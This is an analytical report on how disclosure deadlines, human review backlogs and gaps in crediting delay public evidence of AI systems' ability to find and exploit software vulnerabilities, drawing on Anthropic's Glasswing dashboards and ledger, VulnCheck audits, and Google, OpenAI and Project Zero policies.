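# How disclosure rules and publication incentives delay public evidence of AI hacking results

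## From an AI finding to a public record: the stages and the terms

AI systems built on large language models can search software for security flaws, confirm them and write attacks that exploit them. Few of the people who need to judge this ability can observe it directly, so most rely on security notices, a public catalogue of software flaws, company posts and reports of attacks. All of these arrive late, because someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally keeps it private until the software's makers have had time to fix it. A laboratory that waits for public evidence before strengthening the protection of its own models is therefore reacting to what AI systems could do some time ago.

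As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, counted 37,966 suspected flaws that its models had found in open-source software over the preceding year. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629 of the flaws. Anyone who counted only fixed flaws would therefore have seen under 2% of the models' candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those candidates, so the rest cannot all be assumed to be real flaws.

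### Basic terms

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour of a product that lets someone break its security rules, written or unwritten. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the handling of such flaws since 1988. An exploit is the input or program that uses the vulnerability, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. A finding is a suspected vulnerability that an AI system has flagged, whether or not anyone has checked it.

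A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability is called a zero-day until a patch exists and an n-day afterwards. Usage varies, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reserves "zero-day" for flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure. An n-day can still do harm because users take time to install patches (the patch gap) and because attackers can study a patch for clues to the flaw it repairs. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, cites a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model used public patches to write working browser exploits within hours.

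An advisory is the public notice in which a vendor or maintainer describes the vulnerability and points users to the fix. Most advisories carry an identifier from the CVE Program, an international catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The programme authorises several kinds of organisation to issue records, including large vendors such as Microsoft and Google. GitHub, which hosts most open-source code, runs a separate advisory database whose identifiers begin with GHSA. A vulnerability may have both identifiers, one or neither.

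The custom of telling the vendor first grew out of a long dispute between researchers and software companies. Researchers once reported flaws to the companies in confidence, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue, as the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once. The mailing list Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin founded in 1993, ran on that principle however the vendor responded. Publication embarrassed companies into fixing their products, but it also gave attackers the details on the same day as everyone else. The compromise was to give the vendor time to act before publication, under the threat that the details would come out. Its supporters called this "responsible disclosure", and Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability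 Disclosure* (2010) replaced that name with the present one, partly to get away from the argument over who was being responsible. CERT/CC favors waiting because a public warning with no remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Schneier argues that the wait needs a time limit, since advance notice works only as long as the threat of publication is real. The private period is called the embargo and has usually lasted about 90 days.

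### The stages and the lag

A finding that passes through coordinated disclosure leaves a series of dates behind it. The letters below stand for those dates.

| Date | Event | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| F | An AI system produces the finding | Nothing |
| V | People confirm that it is a real vulnerability | Nothing |
| R | The vendor or maintainer receives a report | Nothing, or a reserved CVE number with no content |
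| P | A fix ships | A new version and, in open-source software, the changed code |
| N | A notice appears (an advisory or a CVE record) | The product, the type of flaw and often a severity rating |
| D | Technical details appear | Enough to check the finding |
| A | Someone publicly credits an AI system | What made the finding |

The order differs slightly from CERT/CC's standard phases, in which validation comes after the report, when the vendor's analysts examine it. Programmes that use AI to search for vulnerabilities often add a check before the report, because a model can produce far more candidates than maintainers can examine. Anthropic calls the step at R "disclosed", although the public learns almost nothing at that point.

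The lag of a finding is the number of days from F to D, and it is the sum of five intervals:

lag = (V − F) + (R − V) + (P − R) + (N − P) + (D − N) = D − F

The intervals are, in order, the time spent checking the finding, waiting to report it, repairing the software, announcing the repair and holding back the details. They add up to the time between the first date and the last. Separating them is useful because different people control each interval, and a rule that shortens one may not change the others.

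In a worked example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the rule that Google's team of vulnerability researchers followed in mid-2026, a vendor ships a fix 47 days after the report, and Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. Those 77 days start at R, the date of the report. If a model had produced the finding 20 days before R, the lag would be 97 days, and outsiders could not work out the first 20 from the policy.

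CVE records have a similar gap. An issuer reserves a number, typically when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE records, leaves out those that are only reserved. Mosk uses the days between reservation and publication to measure how long the vendor knew of a flaw before the public did, and treats the result as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. The measure misses most of what happens before the vendor accepts the report. It also ends when the notice is published, though the technical details may not appear for weeks.

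Some intervals are zero. A vendor that runs an AI system on its own code has nobody to report to, so R coincides with V. CVE records usually appear with the fix and the advisory, in which case P and N fall on the same day.

Other intervals are reversed because the stages happen out of order. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm and warns that these may include false positives, so a maintainer may do the first thorough check after receiving the report. Delay can also let others find and fix a flaw before it is reported. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 18 of Anthropic's public findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Publication can also precede the fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages in which 40.86%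 of the vulnerabilities were fixed only after public disclosure. The sum of the intervals still holds in such cases if the reversed interval is counted as negative.

Some intervals never end. Anthropic leaves the decision to publish an advisory to maintainers, and some have shipped a fix without one, so in those cases N has no date. Other findings have passed validation but are waiting for someone with the time to report them. If a middle event never happens, the two intervals around it merge into one. If D never happens, the finding's lag can't be calculated, and averages over published findings tend to be too short because they leave it out.

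The CVE Program is trying to shorten the wait for a notice through a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which lets AI companies issue CVE records for vulnerabilities that their models find. The company must have a person validate the finding and must notify the supplier before any public disclosure. If the supplier is not a CVE issuer, the company may publish a record after 72 hours, provided no other issuer has done so. The trial does not address the time between the finding and the first contact with the supplier.

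### Claims, details and credit

A finding often becomes public in stages, with outsiders learning three things on different days: that someone claims to have found something, the details needed to check the claim, and the fact that an AI system made the finding.

The first public stage is often a claim made before the full technical details are published. In an early update on Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic described an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The vulnerability already had a patch and an identifier, CVE-2026-5194, but Anthropic put off the full technical analysis to "the coming weeks". This practice long predates AI hacking results. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) discusses an essay about two researchers who showed a conference audience a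 video of an attack on an Apple laptop. The essay's author called this "faux disclosure", which Schneier explained as disclosing a vulnerability "without really disclosing it". Such a claim is some evidence of ability, but its strength depends on the reputation of whoever makes it.

Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, is meant to make early claims checkable later. *About this dashboard* (2026) describes what the ledger shows at each stage. Before the maintainer hears of a finding, the ledger shows only a date and a commitment hash, a digital fingerprint of a sealed document. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the discovery date, severity ratings and status. The project's name and the bug type appear when the embargo ends, normally with the sealed document.

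The document behind each hash gives the location of the flaw in the code, a description and the steps to reproduce it. Once the document is released, anyone can download it, recompute the hash and compare the two. A match proves that the text has not changed since the hash appeared, but someone still has to follow the steps to confirm that the vulnerability is real. The hash also does not prove the commitment date. Anthropic takes that date from internal records and notes that it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed, so an outsider who wants firm dates needs an old copy of the ledger to compare.

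An AI system may be credited when a vulnerability's details are published, long afterwards or never. Maintainers tend to learn of the AI's role before the public does. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, reports that originate with AI are labelled as such. Whether the public record includes that label depends on the maintainer and the record's issuer. The CVE format has an optional field for credits. In *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, Anas Mohiuddin Syed (2026) checked all 4,889 records from a two-week period and found that only 46.9% included any credit. None of the records issued by GitHub, Microsoft or the Linux kernel project did.

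Counts of AI discoveries in CVE records are therefore lower bounds. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records naming an AI system as finder in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, or 2.6% of the 89,749 records published in those ten months. The true share could be much higher, but the records alone are not enough to determine how much.

An AI system's results can be published before the system itself is announced. Mosk shows that the Glasswing companies disclosed nearly twice as many vulnerabilities in March 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic did not announce the project until 7 April, when it said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Some of the model's results were probably public in March, when outsiders had no reason to connect them with a new model. Mosk's monthly totals cannot show which vulnerabilities those were.

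A claim that credits an AI system should also specify what the AI did. In October 2026 researchers published an account of AI-assisted work on two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and Amazon's cloud division reported attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, distinguish AI-assisted research, attempted exploitation and confirmed compromise. They conclude that the evidence does not justify saying that the attackers used AI, even though the researchers did.

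### The lag of a finding and the lag of a capability

Someone who wants to know whether AI systems can do a certain kind of hacking does not need to wait for every finding. One good case is enough. Let E be the date on which outsiders can both check a finding and connect it with an AI system, that is, the later of D and A. The lag in knowledge of the capability is then

capability lag = (earliest E among all findings) − (earliest F among all findings)

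Suppose a system produces three findings of the same kind on days 0, 10 and 20, and the public evidence for them arrives on days 150, 50 and 140. The individual delays are 150, 40 and 120 days, or 103 on average. The capability lag is only 50 days, counted from the first finding on day 0 to the first public evidence on day 50. This lag can be no longer than the delay of the earliest finding, and no shorter than the delay of whichever finding becomes public first. So even if most of a system's findings stay under embargo for months, its abilities may become public fairly soon, provided that one maintainer is fast and someone credits the AI.

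A single case can establish that an AI system is able to find a serious flaw in a web browser, for example, but it is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds or how many false alarms come with each success. Measuring those requires a batch of results with a known total. Lbath and colleagues apply this standard in their map of AI capabilities, where a report covering hundreds of results with a stated total can set a level but a small sample needs further support. They date unattended discovery of real vulnerabilities to about June 2025, when companies on the bug bounty platform HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine. Because this is the date of the first adequate public source, the ability must be at least slightly older, but the map cannot show by how much.

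A developer can also publish totals while keeping the individual findings private, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. By May, according to Lbath and colleagues, security firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they had assessed, including some in code that experts had examined for years. This was much better evidence than the announcement, and it came long before most of the details could be published. But readers could not yet reproduce most of the findings, so they had to trust firms that Anthropic had engaged.

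## Checking findings before they are reported

A disclosure deadline starts when the vendor receives a report, so it doesn't limit how long the finder can wait before reporting. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's open reports, includes several flaws in Apple software reported on 30 October 2026. Each has a deadline of 28 January 2027, 90 days later, and the list has no column for the date of discovery. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publication 90 days after discovery, which is accurate only if the finder reports the flaw immediately. Anthropic's own disclosure policy sets no time limit for notifying maintainers after discovery, only an aim to do so as soon as possible.

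Someone who finds a flaw by hand has usually confirmed it along the way, so the time between finding a flaw and reporting it used to matter less. A model can flag thousands of suspected flaws while a person checks a few. The security firm Trail of Bits spent a week using OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. Its account, *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), concludes that finding bugs is now the easy part and that most of the work comes afterwards, starting with confirming them. Among the large developers, only Anthropic publishes enough totals for outsiders to estimate the size of the resulting backlog.

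### From candidate to report at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic began scanning open-source projects with an early version of Mythos Preview. Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces goes onto a list of candidates. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms. For each one, a firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is a real vulnerability, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check.

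Even a confirmed vulnerability may not be reported immediately. Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports. By May, several maintainers had told the company they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down so they could write patches.

The totals below come from the dashboards Anthropic published on 22 May and 2 November 2026. The row for all reports shows the total Anthropic labels "disclosed".

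| | 22 May | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +14,947 |
| Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | +4,476 |
| Candidates that the firms had confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | +4,283 |
| Reports sent after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | +1,395 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | +2,096 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
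| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | +2,184 |
| Findings that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |

Anthropic's policy describes human review as the general rule for reports, but 63% of the reports it had sent by November went out directly, without going through outside firms, down from 71% in May. In May, Anthropic attributed all of these direct reports to requests from maintainers. By November, it had removed that explanation from its label for them and gave such requests as only one of the reasons.

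A correction also lowered the November totals. Anthropic had found that many of its reports described the same bug as another of its findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn. This made the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements lower than on 2 October. Direct reports seem to account for most of the drop. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic said on 8 October that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports, compared with 3,225 on the November dashboard. If both numbers count the same thing, about a third of the unverified reports were duplicates or withdrawn, and maintainers had to deal with them anyway.

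The table also shows a queue between confirmation and reporting. In May, the firms had confirmed 1,259 more candidates than Anthropic had reported after review, and by November the difference was 4,147. These figures are upper limits on the queue, because the confirmed total includes bugs that someone else had already reported. Still, in May Anthropic counted 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity that it had yet to report. It sent 1,395 reviewed reports between the two dates, or 8.5 a day. At that pace, sending 4,147 reports would take about 16 months.

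### How long the queue would take to clear

Anthropic does not publish an average waiting time for review, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If a queue holds Q candidates and the reviewers finish μ of them a day, the candidate at the back waits

W = Q / μ

days, provided that the reviewers work in order and keep the same pace. The outside firms reviewed 4,476 candidates in the 164 days between the two dashboards, so μ is 27.3 a day. On 2 November they had yet to review 37,966 − 6,376 = 31,590 candidates. W is then 31,590 / 27.3, or about 1,157 days, which is 3.2 years.

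The average does not show a large change in pace, which appears when the period is split at the dashboard's 26 August update. EconoTimes reports 5,008 reviewed candidates for that update. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for VulnCheck, gives a total of 26,153 candidates from the same update.

| Period | New candidates a day | Reviews a day | Unreviewed at the end | Time to clear at that pace |
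|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May to 26 August | 32.6 | 32.4 | 21,145 | 1.8 years |
| 26 August to 2 November | 173.7 | 20.1 | 31,590 | 4.3 years |
| Whole period | 91.1 | 27.3 | 31,590 | 3.2 years |

Over the summer the firms reviewed candidates about as fast as the models produced them, and the queue stayed at about 21,000 candidates. In the autumn new candidates arrived more than eight times as fast as the firms could review them. Part of this increase may be because Anthropic's November dashboard includes other Claude models, while the May one covered only Mythos Preview.

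In June, VulnCheck had published an estimate of 2.4 years in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). The estimate was based on the pace of reports instead of the pace of reviews, with 1,596 reports in roughly 60 days, or 26.6 a day. At that pace, reporting all 23,019 candidates would take 2.4 years, but reporting the 21,423 that Anthropic had not yet reported would take only 2.2 years. The 60 days is probably too short, because Garrity also noted that ten reports had passed the 90-day mark by 9 June. Anthropic had therefore begun reporting by about 11 March, 72 days before the dashboard appeared. For the months from May to November, the same method gives 21.3 reports a day and 4.2 years for the candidates still unreported.

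None of these estimates accounts for the priority Anthropic gives to candidates that look most serious. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. At the summer's pace, the firms could have finished the other 4,450 in about four and a half months if they had reviewed nothing else. A serious finding might therefore wait weeks or months, while a low-rated one might never be reviewed.

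The candidates left in the queue may also be of lower quality. According to Echo, a software supply chain company cited in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the 1,900 candidates reviewed by May were unlikely to be a random sample. Their 90.8% confirmation rate may apply only to the best candidates. If many of the rest are false alarms, the queue holds back less real evidence than its length suggests.

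Candidates that have already gone directly to a maintainer no longer need to wait for review, and removing these 3,225 direct reports cuts the queue to 28,365 and the wait to 2.8 years. Review capacity is harder to predict, because the number of reviews a day fell by more than a third between the summer and the autumn, and Anthropic could reverse that by hiring more firms. It could also let more candidates skip the review, as it did in October.

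### Reports that skip the check

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on the people who validate findings. The service, OSS Scanner, periodically scans projects for free. Kovacs (2026) explained in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that projects that opt in receive the model's reports before anyone has reviewed them. Their maintainers validate the findings themselves instead of waiting for an outside firm to do it.

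Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, give some idea of the drawback of publishing reports before they are reviewed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and had confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. They had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports they had assessed. But outsiders could read the reports a month after Anthropic launched the service, much sooner than the review queue would allow.

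The curl results and the 94.2% confirmation rate on Anthropic's November dashboard measure different things, although VulnCheck cites the first as a reason to doubt the second. The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix. OSS Scanner's reports have had no such review, so the curl results mainly show how much work the reviewers had been saving maintainers. The curl results also come from a single project and 25 decisions.

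The rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% to 94.2% is poor evidence that the models' findings improved. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368, while the number of confirmed ones rose by 1,433. New reviews cannot confirm more candidates than they examine, so earlier verdicts or the counting method must also have changed. Anthropic's notes on changes between updates do not cover these two totals.

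One complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026) was that the public could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code. The dashboards now show this for about a sixth of the candidates, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the rate for the unreviewed majority.

### What the ledger of hashes can prove

Anthropic published its first commitment hashes on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, 2026), and opened the ledger on 22 May. Each sealed document describes the flaw and records the code version, the time of discovery, the severity ratings at the time of sealing and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic left fields empty when it did not know the information or chose not to commit it. Editing the document changes its hash, so an edited finding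 needs a new entry. Anthropic keeps the old hash in the ledger and marks it as withdrawn.

A hash proves that the sealed document existed by the day an outsider first saw the hash. Suppose Claude finds a flaw on 1 March and the hash first appears in the update of 26 August. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company had the finding by 26 August. The only evidence that it had the finding during the previous 178 days is the discovery time Anthropic wrote in the document.

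Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* could have shown more of the time that findings waited to be reported. Anthropic originally said in the ledger that it would publish a hash immediately after an outside firm validated a finding, "as proof of possession". By 26 August the firms had confirmed 4,576 findings, but only 191 of the ledger's 2,736 entries were for findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. Evidently, most hashes were published only after the report or not at all. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates, so at least 80% of the candidates had no public hash. If one of those turns out to be important, Anthropic won't be able to use the ledger to prove when it found it.

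A hash does not show that a finding is correct, and maintainers may disagree with the severity rating inside the document. The number of hashes also does not equal the number of separate flaws. In November, EconoTimes counted 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates and 419 marked as withdrawn, together 28% of the total.

### VulnCheck's audits of the ledger

Since the ledger opened, Garrity has checked it against other public sources. In June it had not been updated for almost three weeks and listed 27 fixed findings, while the dashboard's count was 88 advisories. It omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE Anthropic had named when it announced Glasswing. It also gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its fixed findings, although the others had them.

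By September the ledger had received only two bulk updates, and Garrity found that its "public reveal date" did not match the day a finding appeared there. Anyone who relied on that field would date the public evidence too early. The dashboard also showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, but the main ledger contained 82 CVEs.

Later updates have fixed some of this. The November list includes CVE-2026-4747, along with a CVE for the publishing software Ghost that Garrity had reported missing. Updates are now roughly monthly, with one on 2 October and another on 2 November, though VulnCheck still objects to the bulk batches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted the 2 November totals on 30 November. Anthropic has also relabelled one date field and added a warning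 about another, and each snapshot now has its own hash. These changes make saved copies easier to compare, but a reader without old copies still cannot tell when an entry first appeared.

The gap between the two counts of fixes has grown. On 2 November the dashboard showed 629 patched findings, while the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before revealing a finding, which may explain part of the gap. But maintainers had patched 421 findings by 26 August, 68 days earlier, so the wait should have ended for nearly all of those. Unless Anthropic extended the wait for about half of them, the ledger was out of date on the day it was updated.

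VulnCheck also suspects a bug in the ledger's "disclosed" filter, which returns too many entries. The 5,087 disclosed, 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicate entries add up to 7,377, which is 28 more than the whole ledger. A simpler explanation is that the filter includes the fixed entries. That would leave 189 entries for findings that Anthropic had yet to report, close to the 191 in August. VulnCheck's post also gives two different figures for the number of duplicates, 1,654 and 1,670.

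These discrepancies affect what the public hears. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most omit both the project and the type of bug. Its count of 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic is more useful as a check, because it also draws on CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. Anthropic's dashboard counts 230. The two counts may differ in scope, but someone who used the ledger alone would miss many vulnerabilities that were already public.

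Like VulnCheck, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) questioned the data. It called the small number of patches "weird" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the rest. The shortage of reviewers and maintainers can explain much of the small number, but not the difference of 412 between two counts of the same fixes.

### Google and OpenAI

Google also has people check findings before it reports them, but it publishes no comparable totals. Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built to find vulnerabilities. In August 2025, Google announced a batch of vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found and said, in a statement carried by Slashdot, that it kept "a human expert in the loop before reporting". Google's *A summer of security* directs readers to a public issue tracker for disclosed findings. Google does not say how many candidates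 Big Sleep has produced or how long they wait for expert review.

In a newer Google system, several agents debate each suspected flaw before a person sees it. Consultants from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, then try to reproduce every finding the agents confirm and discard those they can't, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The agents' filtering reduces the consultants' workload, though Google has not said how many findings are waiting.

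Google's Chrome team has less need for such a queue because it can fix its own code. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026) describes agents that write several possible patches, choose the best and test it before a person reviews the result. In May, the team's tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production. Flaws caught before release may never get an advisory, even if they reveal a lot about the model's ability.

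OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every automated finding before the company reports it. The company's Codex Security tool identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days, The Hacker News (2026) reported in March. That is about 378 a day, nearly 14 times the pace at which outside firms have reviewed Anthropic's candidates. OpenAI did not say how many of the findings people had checked or reported, so we cannot use these figures to estimate a waiting time. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, maintainers had asked for fewer false positives, and the company designed the tool to put high-confidence issues first. This probably shortens the queue for human review but leaves some real but uncertain findings unexamined.

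In OpenAI's work with Trail of Bits, engineers also reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer received it, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The project found hundreds of bugs in its first week but produced only 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issue reports. Trail of Bits warns that this public tally is too low because many reports went through private channels.

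Some of the checking may become automatic. In separate work on the Linux kernel, OpenAI's model flagged hundreds of potential issues. It then generated 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user more privileges, and eight demonstrations that leak memory addresses. A working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, and a person can test one faster than analyse the code from scratch. OpenAI has not said what happened to the issues the model did not demonstrate.

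## Disclosure deadlines and how long each one allows

A disclosure deadline is a date on which the finder of a vulnerability will publish it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The finder tells the vendor the date when reporting the vulnerability. The deadline presses the vendor to hurry and, if the finder keeps to it, limits how long the public waits after the report. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their deadlines in November 2026. The new rules will bring most details out sooner, but until January 2028 Project Zero will publish some quickly fixed bugs later than it used to.

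### How a deadline works

The deadline usually runs from the day the finder sends the report. Under its old rule, Project Zero (2019) stated in each report that the details would become public 30 days after a fix, or after 90 days without one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* instead allows 45 days from the first report to CERT/CC, which then forwards it to the vendor, so the vendor has slightly less time. CERT/CC (2000) adopted this limit in October 2000, long before most other organisations adopted theirs.

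The linux-distros mailing list privately warns the makers of Linux distributions about flaws before they are made public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days from the first message to the list, with less than seven preferred. The finder of a Linux kernel flaw must first tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix, so the 14 days come on top of the repair time, and comparing them directly with Project Zero's 90 days would be misleading.

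A patch often replaces the original deadline with a second, shorter wait, so that users can install it before the details come out. Under CERT/CC's rule and Project Zero's new one, however, the date stays the same whether or not a patch exists. The linux-distros list generally treats an issue as public once a fix is in an open code repository, so a patch can end that list's embargo at once.

Policies also differ in what the finder publishes at the end. Project Zero releases its technical report. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, gives a responsive vendor 120 days. If the vendor then has neither a fix nor a good explanation, ZDI's *Disclosure Policy* provides for a "limited advisory" that includes advice on mitigation. This notice (N) may not contain enough for an outsider to check the finding (D). On linux-distros,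 the finder must publish enough for others to fix the flaw but may hold back a working exploit, and is encouraged to release it within 30 days. Someone judging what an AI system can do would often learn more from the exploit than from the rest of the report.

The most common exception is for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, where Google and Anthropic shorten the deadline to seven days. If ZDI cannot reach a vendor, it may also publish early, 15 business days after its first attempt at contact. ZDI sets separate deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days for faulty patches, depending on the danger. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Project Zero also made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors.

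OpenAI has no disclosure deadline. Its policy does "not commit to strict publication timelines", and it usually publishes only when the vendor agrees. It can publish without consent if, for example, the vendor does not respond or fails to act diligently, or if attackers are exploiting the flaw. OpenAI introduced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) because it expected AI systems to make this kind of reporting necessary. Under these terms, a slow but cooperative vendor could keep a finding private indefinitely, and outsiders would have no deadline against which to judge the delay.

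### Project Zero's rules before and after November 2026

Under the 90+30 policy, which Project Zero followed from 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90. A vendor that expected to finish within another 14 days could ask for a grace period, and if Project Zero agreed, it published on day 120 instead.

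In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early public notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products and must pass the fix on to users. Google's AI agent Big Sleep joined the trial and has its own issue tracker, so outsiders can learn that an AI system has reported a flaw in a named product long before they can read the details.

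The notice does not include the flaw's severity. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought this omission could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google benefits when the public loses confidence in its competitors' products. Willis had anticipated the concern about panic when announcing the trial, and hoped that the industry no longer found the mere existence of a flaw alarming. The omission also limits what the notice can show about hacking ability, since a minor bug and a way to take over a phone would look the same.

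On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes X days after the report, whether or not the bug has been patched. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set X at 90 immediately, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The new policy removes the grace period but keeps three exceptions: active exploitation, details that others have already published, and a vendor's request for publication. Project Zero also still expects to make rare exceptions for hardware.

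Project Zero also tried a fixed disclosure date in 2020. Info-Tech Research Group expected that version to improve patches, because vendors that finished early could use the remaining days to refine them. The main goals of the 2026 version are speed and a rule that software can apply automatically.

### Anthropic's shorter limits

Anthropic's old policy allowed 90 days for every vulnerability. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest. The wait between a patch and publication of the full technical details falls from 45 days to 30. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

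Garrity considered two clauses in the old policy contradictory. Under one, Anthropic would share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, and under the other it would wait 45 days after the patch. The new policy keeps both clauses but shortens the periods. They are compatible if the first covers releasing some information and the second covers releasing everything needed to check the finding. On that reading, full details come out 30 days after a patch that arrives in time.

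Anthropic can extend the new limits in several cases. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days, and Anthropic can wait longer after a patch that is hard to install or affects unusually many users. For flaws in critical infrastructure or in an internet standard, it will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor.

The new deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw that day, the deadline is 31 January, two months earlier than the 31 March deadline for a flaw reported the day before. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old terms, so details of flaws reported under the 90-day rule will still be coming out in the spring of 2027.

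The new limits also exclude findings that no person has reviewed, such as those that OSS Scanner sends straight to maintainers. Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to these findings, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. If direct reports stay at 63% of Anthropic's total and the company counts all of them as unreviewed, the new deadlines will cover little more than a third of its reports.

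### Three bugs under the old and new rules

The table shows how many days after the report the finder would publish the details of three bugs: one the vendor fixes on day 10, one it fixes on day 89 and one it never fixes. It assumes that there are no extensions and that the date of the report determines which rule applies.

| Rule | Fixed on day 10 | Fixed on day 89 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
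| Project Zero, 90+30 | 40 | 119 | 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, Full 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, old rule | 55 | 134 | 90 |
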